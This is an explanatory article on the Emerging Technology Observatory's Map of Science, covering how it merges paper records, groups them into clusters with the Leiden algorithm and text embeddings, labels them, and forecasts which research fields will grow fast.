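# The ETO Map of Science: how it groups research papers and tracks emerging fields

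## What the Map of Science is and what data it uses

The Map of Science is a free online tool that sorts the world's published research into groups of related papers. People use it to find areas of research, see who works in them and judge how fast they are growing. It belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the public data platform of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies new technologies and their consequences for security. After its October 15, 2026 update, the map held hundreds of millions of publications in more than 91,000 groups.

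An algorithm forms the Map's groups from the papers themselves, and users then look at what each group contains. Most other ways of searching the literature start with a keyword or a category from a list, and these don't work well for a subject so new that its researchers have not settled on a term for it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Map gives examples of areas that emerged from the grouping without anyone at ETO defining them first: drug screening with organoids (miniature tissues grown from patients' cells), machine learning models that predict air quality, and methods for keeping power grids running through natural disasters.

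The grouping starts from citations. When a paper on tree frogs cites an older one, ETO calls the link between them a direct citation. People who study tree frogs mostly cite other work on tree frogs, so the links are concentrated among those papers. A cluster is a group of papers, usually some hundreds, with stronger links to one another than to papers outside the group. An older page of ETO's *Documentation* on the clusters, which gives the tree-frog example, adds that researchers may also cite people in their professional network, so a cluster can reflect acquaintance or a common language as well as a topic. Since December 2025, ETO has also linked papers with similar titles and abstracts. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021), which describes the first version of the clusters, traces the principle to the historian of science Thomas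 Kuhn, who proposed finding research communities through what scientists write to one another rather than by asking them.

### What the user sees

On a desktop computer, the Map opens as a field of dots, one for each cluster. A dot's color shows the most common discipline among the cluster's papers from the last five years, and its size shows the number of papers from that period. Clusters with many links between them are placed close together, so neighboring dots are probably related. The distances between dots are only approximate, because showing them exactly would take thousands of dimensions. ETO therefore generates several flat layouts and keeps the one that differs least from the others.

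Filters on the left narrow the clusters by subject, growth rate or other properties. The list view shows the remaining clusters in a table, largest first, and is the only view that lets users export data. The summary view pools them and shows their leading fields, languages, articles and research organizations. Clicking a dot or a row opens that cluster's page, which has a title, a short description, growth figures, the most prolific authors and organizations, and a list of key papers. ETO lists a paper as key if it has many citations, has especially dense connections to the rest of the cluster, or cites between 100 and 1,000 other works, which ETO treats as a sign of a review article.

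The Map has no search box for a person or a single paper. In *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024), a CSET presentation to research funders, two ETO staff members warned that users cannot find an organization outside a cluster's top ten. A small laboratory could therefore do a cluster's most important work and never appear by name. The presenters said the Map was originally meant for high-level trend analysis and "horizon scanning", and pointed funders who wanted to follow particular grantees to other databases.

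### Makers and releases

Dewey Murdick of CSET conceived the project, and Ilya Rahkovsky built the first set of clusters. Jennifer Melot, Neha Singh and Brian Love developed the original interface. Many of the algorithms and metrics came from the company SciTech Strategies, whose researchers Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans co-authored the 2021 paper.

CSET released a prototype on October 6, 2021. In the announcement, which Price (2021) reproduced in *New Interactive Resource*, CSET reported more than 260 million documents and about 100,000 clusters. ETO started in October 2022 with an updated Map as one of its first three tools, and added a filter for AI safety research in December 2023. On December 15, 2025, it replaced all the clusters with new ones built from both citations and text. The new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones, as ETO pointed out in *Big changes to the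 Map of Science*, so a cluster number recorded before that date no longer leads to the same group of papers.

Until April 2026, users could tell clusters apart only by that number and a list of keywords. ETO then added titles and summaries written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google language model. The model is given each cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers, but not the papers themselves. A second prompt checks the wording for neutrality and length. ETO staff check a sample for invented statements, but they warn that some may remain. The quickest way to check a title that looks odd is to look at the cluster's list of key papers.

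In July 2026, ETO published a downloadable dataset of the clusters. It then launched a companion tool, the Map of Patents, on July 28, according to the change log in the tool's *Documentation*. The tool sorts patent documents from 107 patent authorities into more than 116,000 clusters. The cluster dataset's page, last revised on July 16, still lists the Map of Patents as forthcoming.

The number of research clusters has varied over the years. Rahkovsky and colleagues reported 126,915 in 2021, CSET (2023) reported just over 85,000, and the 2025 rebuild produced nearly 92,000. These totals depend on the data and settings used in each run, so a smaller total isn't evidence that science has fewer topics.

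### The Merged Academic Corpus

ETO builds the clusters from the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's collection of over 280 million scholarly articles. These include working papers and preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) as well as journal and conference papers. CSET assembles the corpus from outside databases, and almost none of the databases used for the 2021 prototype remain.

| Source | What it is | 2021 | 2026 |
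|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Academic Graph | Microsoft's database of papers and citations | yes | no |
| Web of Science | Clarivate's commercial citation database | yes | no |
| Dimensions | Digital Science's commercial database | yes | no |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) | Chinese-language academic database | yes | no |
| arXiv | Open preprint server | yes | yes |
| Papers with Code | Site that linked machine learning papers to their code | yes | unclear |
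| The Lens | Commercial database of papers and patents | no | yes |
| OpenAlex | Open database, widely seen as the successor to Microsoft's | no | yes |
| Semantic Scholar | Open database, partly with full texts | no | yes |

Microsoft had already announced the end of its database when the prototype appeared. Web of Science left the corpus in 2025, as ETO moved toward open sources. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO put the loss at roughly 7% of publications and found it fairly even across regions and fields, with no notable effect on overall counts. A single cluster of a few hundred papers, however, could have lost much more than 7% without noticeably changing those counts.

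ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists Papers with Code among five current sources, but its *Documentation* for the cluster dataset lists only the other four. Papers with Code disappeared in mid-2025, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), so ETO most likely updated one page and not the other. The discrepancy matters little because the site mostly pointed to papers that other sources also hold.

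### Merging duplicate records

The same paper often appears in several of these databases, and sometimes twice in one. In 2021 Rahkovsky and colleagues began with 382.8 million records and had 237.6 million left after merging, so about 38% of the records were duplicates. A duplicate left in the data makes a field look bigger than it is and may split a paper's citations between two entries.

ETO's software first cleans the titles and abstracts by stripping out accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces. It sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper) occurs more than ten times, because these tend to be generic entries that cause false matches. It then treats two records as the same paper if any one of these conditions holds:

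- They agree on at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references, DOI.
- They agree on one of those four items and also on the year or the authors' surnames.
- They have the same year, and their titles and abstracts, run together and reduced to a short digital fingerprint, differ in at most two places.

Empty fields never count as agreement. Take an invented survey paper that its authors posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024:

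| Item | Preprint record | Journal record | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Multi-robot search in fog: a survey | Multi robot search in fog – a survey | yes, once cleaned |
| Abstract | first version | rewritten | no |
| References | 80 works | the same 80 and 9 more | no |
| DOI | none | present | no |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | no |
| Surnames | Okafor, Lindqvist | Okafor, Lindqvist | yes |

The two records meet the second condition, because their titles and surnames both agree, so they are merged. They fail the first condition because only the title agrees among the four main items, and the third because their years differ. The 2021 rule would have kept them separate, since it required either agreement on three of the six items or matching fingerprints and the same year. The merged record takes the earlier year, 2023, and the title and abstract of the later version. To break the tie between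 venues, ETO chooses the name that comes last in dictionary order, which it admits is "semi-arbitrary".

ETO chose these rules after testing several variants on pairs of records that people had judged by hand. The software can still merge records of different papers or fail to merge records of the same paper. If two teams publish different papers under the same title in the same year, the papers meet the second condition, and the software will merge their records unless the title is common enough for the filter to catch. A failed merge is more likely when a record contains little information, or when one database lists a paper's Chinese title and another lists its English title. If the same paper appears twice in a list of key papers, the software has failed to merge its records.

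Many records are incomplete. About half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract, a quarter have no venue and 21% list no author. Of the distinct organizations in the data, 28% have no country recorded, so a cluster's country figures cover only the papers for which ETO could determine a country.

### What the data miss

New papers take time to reach the databases and then the corpus. The software collects new data weekly, but the sources update on their own schedules, and ETO's rule of thumb is that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. The missing papers can hide a field's growth. Suppose researchers in a field publish 1,000 papers in 2022, 1,200 in 2023, 1,440 in 2024 and 1,728 in 2025, an increase of 20% each year. Early in 2026, the corpus might hold all the papers from the first two years, 90% of those from 2024 and 70% of those from 2025. A user would then count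 1,000, 1,200, 1,296 and 1,210 papers, so the field's growth would seem to slow in 2024 and the field would seem to shrink in 2025, though it grew by 20% in both years.

If other fields all dip in the same year, the lag is almost certainly the cause. The Map's growth rating is partly protected because it ranks clusters against one another, so a delay that reduced every cluster equally would not change the ranking. But some sources and types of data arrive later than others, and a field whose papers come mainly from the slower ones can drop in the ranking for that reason alone. ETO is cautious with its own figures. Its 2026 update of the Research Almanac, a sister tool with statistics on research fields, stops at papers from 2024 (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

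The Map of Science leaves out research that is never published, which may include military and commercial work. ETO says it has no way of knowing how much of this research exists. If a company stops publishing, the Map cannot show whether it has also stopped the research.

The third gap is in Chinese-language literature. CNKI supplied much of it for the early corpus, but in March 2023 CSET and many university libraries learned that their access was changing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the work of American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions. CSET was one of the think tanks it mentioned, as CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* acknowledges. ETO now has no access to many China-based journals. In 2021, 33.5 million of the corpus's 237.6 million unique documents, about 14%, were in Chinese. In the present corpus, the most common title language after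 English is Japanese, at 5%, so Chinese can account for no more than 5% of titles.

The Map still includes papers that Chinese scientists publish in international journals, so it is least reliable for subjects they publish on mostly in domestic journals. In those subjects, a cluster may be too small or missing, and China's share of the papers may be too low. ETO's Research Almanac leaves out everything without an English title or abstract, and its *Documentation* gives the lost access as the reason. The Map has no such restriction, so it mixes nearly complete English coverage with patchy Chinese coverage, and users can't tell the two apart by a dot's color or size.

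### What is open to download

The corpus is closed because part of it comes under license from commercial providers. The clusters have been open since July 16, 2026, when ETO put them on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. The Map's documentation still describes the underlying datasets as unavailable, which is out of date. The download gives each cluster's number, title, summary, size, fields and keywords, along with its top papers, authors, organizations, countries and sources. The papers come with DOIs and OpenAlex numbers, so a user can look them up elsewhere. ETO's list of what the download contains does not include the growth rating or forecast. To get the rating, a user has to add its column in the Map's list view and export the table as a CSV file.

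A separate download, the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, adds CSET's labels to individual papers in that open database. ETO's *Documentation* dates the overlay to April 2024. The labels give the language of each paper's title and abstract, and whether CSET's models classified it as relevant to subjects including AI, AI safety, robotics and cybersecurity. With these labels, a user can count the AI safety papers from a given year without using the clusters.

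## How papers are sorted into clusters

To form the clusters, ETO treats the corpus as a network in which links join related papers. An algorithm then looks for a way to divide the network into groups that keeps as many links as possible inside them. In December 2025, ETO changed what counts as a link but kept the same algorithm.

### Why the first clusters used direct citation

Citations can connect two papers in three ways. In direct citation, one paper cites the other. In bibliographic coupling, both cite the same earlier paper, and in co-citation, a later paper cites both. Co-citation leaves out new papers that nobody has cited yet, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out.

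Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, compared three citation-based clustering methods. They tested the methods on papers with at least 100 references, nearly half of which were review papers, and assumed that each paper covered a coherent subject. A good clustering should then gather most of a paper's references into a few clusters, and direct citation did this best. Because all three methods use the same reference lists that the test measures, the result can rank them against one another but can't show that their clusters match what a specialist would call a topic.

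Citations could also reveal a new topic sooner than subject headings could. In 1970, Kuhn asked how anyone could have identified the phage group, a circle of biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria, before it became famous. He suggested looking at conferences, draft manuscripts and "linkages among citations", among other things. Eugene Garfield, who founded the first large citation index, had already given an example in 1955. Hans Selye published an influential paper on the body's response to stress in 1946, and other researchers were citing it years before indexers had a subject heading for the topic.

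For decades, computers were not powerful enough to use direct citation on this scale. The first map of all science, in 1974, covered 1,832 highly cited papers and used co-citation. According to Klavans and Boyack, the first such map built from direct citations appeared in 2012, with about 10 million papers.

### Modularity

Modularity is a score for how far links fall inside clusters more often than chance would give. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, give a formula that can be written as:

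*Q* = (1 / 2*m*) × Σ (*e* − γ × *K*² / 2*m*)

Here *m* is the number of links in the network, and Σ sums the results over all clusters. For each cluster, *e* is the number of links inside it, counted twice because each link has two ends. *K* is the sum of the number of links each of its papers has, including links to papers outside the cluster. *K*² / 2*m* is the expected value of *e* if every paper kept its number of links but the links were placed at random. The user chooses the resolution, γ, and its standard value is 1.

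In a network of six papers, A, B and C all link to one another, as do D, E and F, and one more link joins C to D. The network has seven links, so 2*m* is 14. Each triangle has three internal links, so *e* is 6. Its papers have 2, 2 and 3 links, so *K* is 7 and the expected value is 49 / 14, or 3.5. Each triangle therefore adds 2.5, and the score for two clusters is 5 / 14, or about 0.36. If all six papers form one cluster, *e*, *K* and the expected value are all 14, and the score is 0.

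A different resolution can make a different division win. The table compares these two divisions with a third, in which C and D each stand alone:

| Resolution | One cluster | Two triangles | Four clusters (A–B, C, D, E–F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | **0.36** | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | −1.50 | −0.39 | **−0.35** |

The same happens with real papers. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (Bascur, Verberne and colleagues, 2024) used three clusterings of about 2.9 million biomedical papers. The lowest resolution gave 297 clusters, one ten times higher gave 2,469, and one a hundred times higher gave 21,659. *Clustering scientific publications* (2025) reports an experiment in which the algorithm sorted papers from two known fields into 30 clusters, and papers from one of the fields appeared in 29 of them. A large subject is therefore likely to be spread across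 many clusters on the Map.

### The Leiden algorithm

No known method can find the highest-scoring division of a large network in a practical amount of time, so algorithms search for a good one. The Leiden algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It starts with every paper in a cluster of its own and goes through the papers in random order. If moving a paper to another cluster would raise the score, it moves the paper and puts its neighbors back in line for another check.
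2. It takes each resulting cluster apart and rebuilds it from single papers, merging only those with strong enough links. Some clusters come back as several parts.
3. It treats each part as a single point, which gives a smaller network, and starts moving points again.

The Leiden algorithm stops when it finds no further improvement. Its predecessor, the Louvain algorithm, lacks Leiden's second step. Louvain can move the only paper connecting two halves of a cluster into another cluster, leaving the halves grouped together with no link between them. Traag and colleagues found in tests that up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. They also proved that every Leiden cluster is connected, so a chain of links joins any two of its papers. Papers at opposite ends of a long chain may still have little in common.

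Modularity also has a resolution limit, which means that in a large network, the best score may come from merging small groups into bigger ones. Traag and colleagues describe an alternative score without this problem, the Constant Potts Model, which compares the density of links in a cluster with a fixed threshold.

CSET probably used the Constant Potts Model in 2021, although its paper describes the method as modularity-maximizing. The paper reports a resolution of 0.0001615. With that value in the modularity formula, a single cluster of all papers would score 0.9998, and any division that cut more than about 0.016% of the links would score lower. Maximizing modularity is therefore very unlikely to have produced CSET's hundreds of thousands of clusters. If CSET did use the Constant Potts Model, the resolution limit is less of a concern for small fields.

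### The 2021 procedure

Rahkovsky and colleagues began with 1.4 billion citation links and about 55 million papers that each had at least one reference and at least one citation. They tried 20 resolution values and kept the one closest to their target of several hundred papers per cluster. It produced 224,000 preliminary clusters, ranging from two papers to more than 20,000. They report an average of 468 papers per cluster, which fits the 104.9 million papers that the clusters held at the end. The initial 55 million would average about 245.

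The team then deleted every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, because these were noisy and changed from run to run, which left 126,915 clusters. It assigned papers from the deleted clusters, and papers that had only references or only citations, to the remaining cluster with which they had the most citation links. The team placed about 41 million papers in the first round and 9 million in a second, and left out another four million whose links were too weak.

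Papers without any recorded citation link could not be clustered. This affected papers in some languages far more than others. Of 12.1 million documents with Japanese titles, only about 500,000 had a recorded link.

### The procedure since December 2025

The Emerging Technology Observatory said it changed its method because clusters built from citations alone sometimes contained papers on unrelated subjects. It explained that a paper could end up in a cluster simply because it cited another paper there. For example, a biologist might cite a statistics paper for a formula without working on statistics.

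The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now also compares papers' titles and abstracts. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The model covers many languages, and ETO first translates texts in any other language into English. ETO then links each paper to the ten papers with the most similar embeddings, according to the notes it published with its code.

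About half of the corpus has no abstract, so the comparison often uses only the title. The share is probably lower among clustered papers, because the most incomplete records tend to lack citation links too. A title such as "Fault detection in transformers" could belong to a paper on electrical equipment or one on neural networks. Citations help separate such papers. Bascur and colleagues cite earlier work in which citation maps were better than text maps at separating topics that share a word.

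#### Combining text and citations

A citation link from a paper with *N* references has a weight of 1/*N*, so a citation from a paper with few references counts for more than one from a long review. A text link's weight comes from the similarity of the two texts. ETO then rescales both sets so that the text links and the citation links have the same total weight.

Suppose the text weights add up to 300 and the citation weights to 100. ETO would multiply every text weight by 0.25 and every citation weight by 0.75, which brings both totals to 75. Two papers with a text weight of 0.8 and a citation weight of 0.1 would then have a link of 0.2 + 0.075, or 0.275. Without the citation link, they would still have a link of 0.2. Either citations or similar text is enough to link two papers in this hybrid network, although ETO's announcement described the new clusters as groups of papers that cite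 one another and have similar text.

#### Which papers shape the clusters

ETO doesn't let every paper take part in the initial clustering. Its *Documentation* states that it screens out articles unless they meet one of these conditions:

- They have 10 or more references and are over four years old.
- They "cite at least one other article", have at least one citation themselves, and "were published more than 1,000 days ago".

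Both conditions require a paper to be more than 1,000 days old (about two years and nine months). Under the rule as written, a paper from 2024 had no influence on the shape of the clusters released in December 2025, however many citations it had. It could only be added to a cluster that had already been formed.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) probably did keep recent papers out, but the evidence is mixed. ETO repeated the rule word for word in July 2026, and the rule makes sense as a way to keep the clusters stable, because new papers have had little time to collect citations. According to ETO's code notes, however, a paper needs only a title and at least one reference or citation, with no age limit. The notes may describe a different version of the procedure, since they also differ from the *Documentation* on another setting.

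#### From five runs to the final clusters

The Leiden algorithm makes random choices, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. ETO therefore runs it five times. It drops the link between two papers if they share a cluster in fewer than three of those runs, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. This is the other setting on which the code notes differ. In the notes, a link stays if the papers share a cluster in even one run.

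ETO then runs the algorithm once more on the remaining papers and links, with a target of about 100,000 clusters. It deletes clusters with fewer than 50 papers and moves their papers to the clusters they have the strongest links with. Finally, it uses the same method to place the papers it screened out at the start. A specialty with only 40 eligible papers will therefore end up in a larger cluster.

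### Stability and accuracy

Rahkovsky and colleagues used two measures to assess the quality of the 2021 method. One was modularity, which averaged 0.183 over repeated runs. With so many small clusters, almost no links would fall inside a cluster by chance, so this score roughly equals the share of links that did, about 18%.

The team also looked at 1.6 million review articles, assuming that each review covers one topic. On average, 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. That is far more than would be expected by chance with over 100,000 clusters, but someone who opens only the review's cluster will miss about three-quarters of the works it cites.

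Both figures barely changed from run to run, which the team took as a sign of great stability. But two runs can get the same score with different papers in each cluster. In the same study, the team found that its forecasts for AI clusters varied in accuracy, mainly because the papers in those clusters changed between runs.

The current *Documentation* gives a more direct measure of stability. On average, fewer than 1% of papers switch clusters from one run to the next. ETO had already removed the links that varied most, which accounts for some of this stability. Stable clusters can also be useless, as they would be if papers were sorted by the first letter of their titles. The *Documentation* gives no figure for how well the new clusters match real topics.

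Bascur and colleagues tested this kind of match on biomedical papers, which the US National Library of Medicine labels by subject. For each subject, they picked the clusters with the most papers on it and calculated the share of those clusters' papers that had its label. Diseases came first and places last in all 45 combinations of settings for citation maps. Organisms and anatomy also did well, while health care, information science and whole scientific disciplines were near the bottom. Maps built from text had the same five best and four worst categories, so adding text to citations probably won't fix the weak ones.

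A likely cause is that a paper can have several topics but only one cluster. A study of malaria in Kenya usually joins other malaria studies, so research on Kenya is spread over hundreds of clusters. *Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps by linking documents* (Bascur, Costas and Verberne, 2024) warns that someone looking for a cluster about a country may wrongly conclude that little research on that country exists. It also cites a study in which papers on invasion biology (the spread of species into new regions) were scattered among clusters about particular species.

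These tests cover only biomedicine, and neither used ETO's clusters. Still, ETO's method has the same basic limit, so for subjects defined by a place, a profession or a broad discipline, it's safer to filter for the subject and look at all the matching clusters together.

### Positions, keywords and titles

Once the clusters exist, software gives each one a place on the map and a description. Each step can mislead in its own way.

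The flat layout can give a cluster misleading neighbors. A cluster on medical imaging may have strong links to both radiology and computer vision. If those two fields are far apart on the map, the layout program must place the cluster near one of them or in the space between, next to clusters it has little to do with. The lists of the clusters it cites most and the clusters that cite it most are a better guide to related research than its position on the map.

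To find a cluster's keywords, a program called YAKE extracts 20 phrases from its titles and abstracts. ETO removes common English words and single words that already appear in a longer phrase, then keeps the five best. YAKE selects prominent phrases, so it can pick up a method or a stock expression that reveals little about the subject. In a cluster with two themes, all five keywords may come from the larger one.

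The machine-written titles and summaries have the same problems, because the language model works partly from the keywords. It also receives the titles of the central papers, which are the least likely to reveal a side topic. Leiden University's labeling tool, which van Eck describes in *publicationclassificationlabeling*, instead uses a sample of paper titles from each cluster. ETO's *New update to the Map of Science* announced that the cluster titles would appear on the map, in the list and on each cluster's page, so a wrong title will mislead users in all three views. If the key papers seem to fall into two subjects, the cluster is probably mixed, and its title may fit only one of them.

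### New papers and re-clustering

About once a month, ETO adds new papers to the existing clusters. Each goes to the cluster it has the strongest links with and usually stays there, although a recent paper may move as it gains citations. ETO creates new clusters only in a re-clustering, when it recomputes all of them. The last one was in 2025. Rahkovsky and colleagues expected one every three to five years and warned that the clusters could miss a field that developed within one to three years.

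Suppose researchers start working on a new type of battery in 2026 and publish 300 papers on it in a year. The new papers mostly cite older work, so 200 might join a cluster on sodium batteries and 100 a cluster on solid electrolytes. The Map would then show two older clusters growing but no cluster for the new battery, and the titles of those two clusters might not mention it. A user could notice it by opening the growing clusters and checking whether the newest key papers share a subject missing from the cluster's title.

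A re-clustering in 2027 might not give the new field its own cluster. If the 1,000-day rule applies, even a paper published on January 1, 2026 would be too recent for the initial clustering until late September 2028. The field could get its own cluster only after that, and only if at least 50 of its papers were grouped together.

Re-clustering also breaks the record of how fields develop. If the battery papers did form their own cluster in 2029, it would have a new number, and the Map would not show that it had split off from two older clusters. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the Map as a picture of a single point in time that does not capture fields branching or merging. The growth figures on a cluster's page come from the publication dates of the papers now in it, so after a re-clustering they may cover years before that cluster existed.

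## How the Map predicts which clusters will grow fast

The Map has two measures of growth. The growth rating is a percentile that ranks a cluster's growth over the past three years against that of all other clusters, so a cluster rated 90 grew faster than 90% of them. The extreme growth forecast is a yes-or-no prediction of whether a cluster will grow by at least 8% a year over the next three years.

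The two can give very different results. In an early comparison, CSET counted 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but only 4,187 with a forecast of extreme growth. Among clusters with more than 10% AI papers, the numbers were 4,124 and 597. Small clusters probably explain part of the gap, because they can grow by 8% with a few extra papers but were too small to get a forecast.

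The Map originally used a formula with four predictors to forecast which clusters would grow fast. ETO replaced it with a neural network in 2026 because only about one in ten of the clusters the formula flagged had actually grown fast, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. The Map's documentation and most of the published evidence still concern the formula.

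### What counts as extreme growth

Rahkovsky and colleagues define extreme growth by publication share, a cluster's papers in a year divided by all papers in that year. The Emerging Technology Observatory says only "8% or more annual growth" in its documentation, which a reader could easily take to mean growth in the number of papers.

When world output is rising, a cluster's paper count can grow much faster than its share of that output. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) developed the forecasting method on Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of papers and citations. Its newer dataset has 1.98 million papers from 2008 and 2.39 million from 2011, an increase of about 6.6% a year. A cluster with 100 papers in 2008 that grew by 8% a year would have 126 papers in 2011, but its share would have risen by only 1.3% a year. To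 raise its share by 8% a year, it would need 153 papers in 2011, or growth of about 15% a year.

The starting point matters too. Growth counts from the year in which the cluster's share was highest, up to the time of the forecast:

*annual growth* = (*share in the target year* / *share in the peak year*)^(1 / *years between them*) − 1

Klavans and colleagues describe a cluster whose share peaked in 2012 and then dipped. From the forecast year, 2014, to the target year, 2017, its share grew by 14.8% a year. Measured from the 2012 peak, its share grew by only 6.3% a year, so the cluster missed the threshold. Measuring from the peak keeps out clusters that are only recovering from a dip, so anyone who checks a forecast against only the three years from forecast to target may get the wrong answer.

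CSET explains that the 8% threshold comes from business portfolio analysis, which uses 10% growth in revenue. The threshold is a convention, and a forecast of fast growth counts as wrong if the cluster grows by 7.9%.

### The four predictors

Klavans and colleagues tried ten indicators and kept four. CSET's version of their formula is:

*score* = 0.473 × *paper vitality* + 0.292 × *growth stage* + 0.113 × *papers in top sources* + 0.100 × *citation vitality*

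- Paper vitality measures how new the cluster's papers are. Each paper counts as 1 / (age + 1), and the measure is the average. Three papers aged 0, 1 and 3 years count as 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives 0.58.
- Growth stage is 1 / (1 + years since the cluster's share peaked). It is 1 for a cluster at its peak and 0.25 three years later.
- Papers in top sources is the logarithm of the number of papers in the 250 journals and conferences with the highest citation scores.
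- Citation vitality measures how recent the citations to the cluster's papers are.

CSET standardizes each predictor by subtracting the average for all clusters and dividing by the standard deviation. A cluster with a value of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the average.

Growth stage is a strong predictor by itself. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, Klavans and colleagues found that 17.9% of those at their peak that year went on to extreme growth, compared with 6.7% of those one year past their peak, 1.6% of those two years past and 0.13% of those five years past.

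Growth stage and paper vitality together make up more than three-quarters of the formula's weight, and both come from the cluster's publishing history. The formula therefore mostly picks clusters that are already growing, on the assumption that they will continue to grow. It is unlikely to flag a field before its growth begins. It also has no direct measure of whether growth is about to end. Klavans and colleagues named the lack of data on researchers entering and leaving a field as a weakness.

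CSET's citation vitality differs from the measure in the original study. Klavans and colleagues measured whether the works cited by a cluster's papers had become newer compared with the cluster's previous ten years, in order to detect old fields that had made a new discovery. CSET instead measured how recently other papers had cited the cluster, but kept the weight of 0.100 that the original team had estimated for its own measure. That weight is the smallest of the four, so the change probably has a modest effect on most scores, but the formula lost its only predictor designed to detect revivals. The abbreviation "cvit" stands for paper vitality in the original study and citation vitality in CSET's paper.

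### Two forecasts from 2014

Klavans and colleagues published the scores of the ten computing clusters that ranked highest in 2014. One was about software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how data travel. Another was about saving energy in mobile phone networks. The table gives each cluster's standardized values and, after the equals sign, what they add to its score.

| Predictor | Weight | Software-defined networks | Cellular network energy efficiency |
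|---|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | 0.473 | 5.03 = 2.379 | 4.13 = 1.953 |
| Growth stage | 0.292 | 3.47 = 1.013 | 3.47 = 1.013 |
| Papers in top sources | 0.113 | 3.12 = 0.353 | 2.32 = 0.262 |
| Change in age of cited works | 0.100 | 0.54 = 0.054 | 0.24 = 0.024 |
| **Score** | | **3.80** | **3.25** |
| **Growth a year to 2017** | | **45.9%** | **−1.0%** |

Both clusters were at their peak in 2014, so growth stage didn't contribute to the difference in their scores, which came mostly from paper vitality. Eight of the ten clusters passed the 8% threshold. The cluster on the internet of things grew fastest, at 54.8% a year, but had the lowest score of the ten, 3.21, so a higher score didn't reliably mean faster growth within this group.

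The formula's score can only rank clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues call it a probability, but all ten scores are above 3, and a probability cannot be higher than 1. The weights come from a probit regression, a method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Getting a probability from it requires adding a constant and converting the sum with the normal curve, and the formula leaves out both steps. In 2020, CSET ranked the 55,975 clusters that had at least 20 papers from the past 12 months and flagged the top 2,000, or 3.6%. Because that number was fixed, CSET would have flagged 2,000 clusters even in a period when hardly any grew that fast.

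### The FUSE target

Klavans and colleagues judged their forecasts by a standard from FUSE, a program that ran from 2011 to 2017 at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. FUSE tried to detect emerging technologies in papers and patents two to five years ahead, and Murdick was its first manager. After consulting potential users, the program decided that a list of terms expected to become prominent was useful only if at least 33% of them did (precision) and the list included at least 50% of all the terms that became prominent (recall).

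The Critical Success Index (CSI), which weather forecasters use for rare events, combines the two. It is the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events. If 100 clusters have extreme growth and a model raises 150 alarms, of which 50 are correct, there are 100 false alarms and 50 missed events. The CSI is then 50 / 200, or 25%. This value became the target. The index excludes clusters that had no extreme growth and raised no alarm. Because very few clusters have extreme growth, counting the others would give a very high score to a model that never raised an alarm.

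The team tested the formula on two sets of Scopus clusters, one built from papers up to 2012 and the other from papers up to 2018. When the team included all clusters, neither set reached 25% in any year. With only clusters of at least 20 papers, the newer set was above 25% every year, and the older set was above 25% in every forecast year except 2010 to 2012, a dip the team could not explain.

Leaving out small clusters makes sense because a cluster with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to pass the threshold, so two papers can decide the outcome. But the restriction means that the good results are weak evidence of how well the predictions work for fields in their first years, when they may have fewer than 20 papers a year.

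Results for forecasts made in 2014 varied widely by field. The CSI values below follow from the team's reported precision and recall.

| Field | Clusters with extreme growth, 2012 set | Precision | Recall | CSI, 2012 set | CSI, 2018 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 139 | 46% | 68% | 38% | 37% |
| Computing | 172 | 43% | 65% | 35% | 41% |
| Biochemistry | 98 | 42% | 62% | 34% | 29% |
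| Medicine | 113 | 35% | 51% | 26% | 31% |
| Basic physics | 10 | 36% | 50% | 26% | 17% |
| Engineering | 163 | 34% | 50% | 25% | 29% |
| Sustainability | 134 | 31% | 46% | 22% | 20% |
| Infectious disease | 21 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 30% |
| Civics (politics, law, economics, management) | 155 | 20% | 30% | 13% | 22% |

Six of the nine fields reached 25% in each set, though not the same six. The figures for basic physics and infectious disease are based on few events, so a handful of clusters can change them substantially. Civics and sustainability fell short of 25% in both sets. The team suggested that growth in these two fields might appear earlier in the media and on the internet than in research papers.

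### Future information in the tests

A backcast is a forecast made from an old snapshot of the data and scored against what happened afterwards. The test is fair only if the snapshot contains nothing from later years, which is difficult to ensure with clusters. The 2018 set placed papers from 2014 partly by the citations they received between 2015 and 2018. If a field grew quickly in those years, its new papers would have helped group the older ones into a cluster that a forecaster in 2014 could not have had.

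Klavans and colleagues suspected that such leaks also create small clusters that never existed as research communities. Among the ten computing clusters that ranked highest for 2014 in the 2018 set, the five largest all had extreme growth, but only one of the five smallest did. One of the failures, whose share fell by 77% a year, had 80 papers with no clear common theme. Forecasts for small clusters whose key papers have little in common therefore deserve more doubt.

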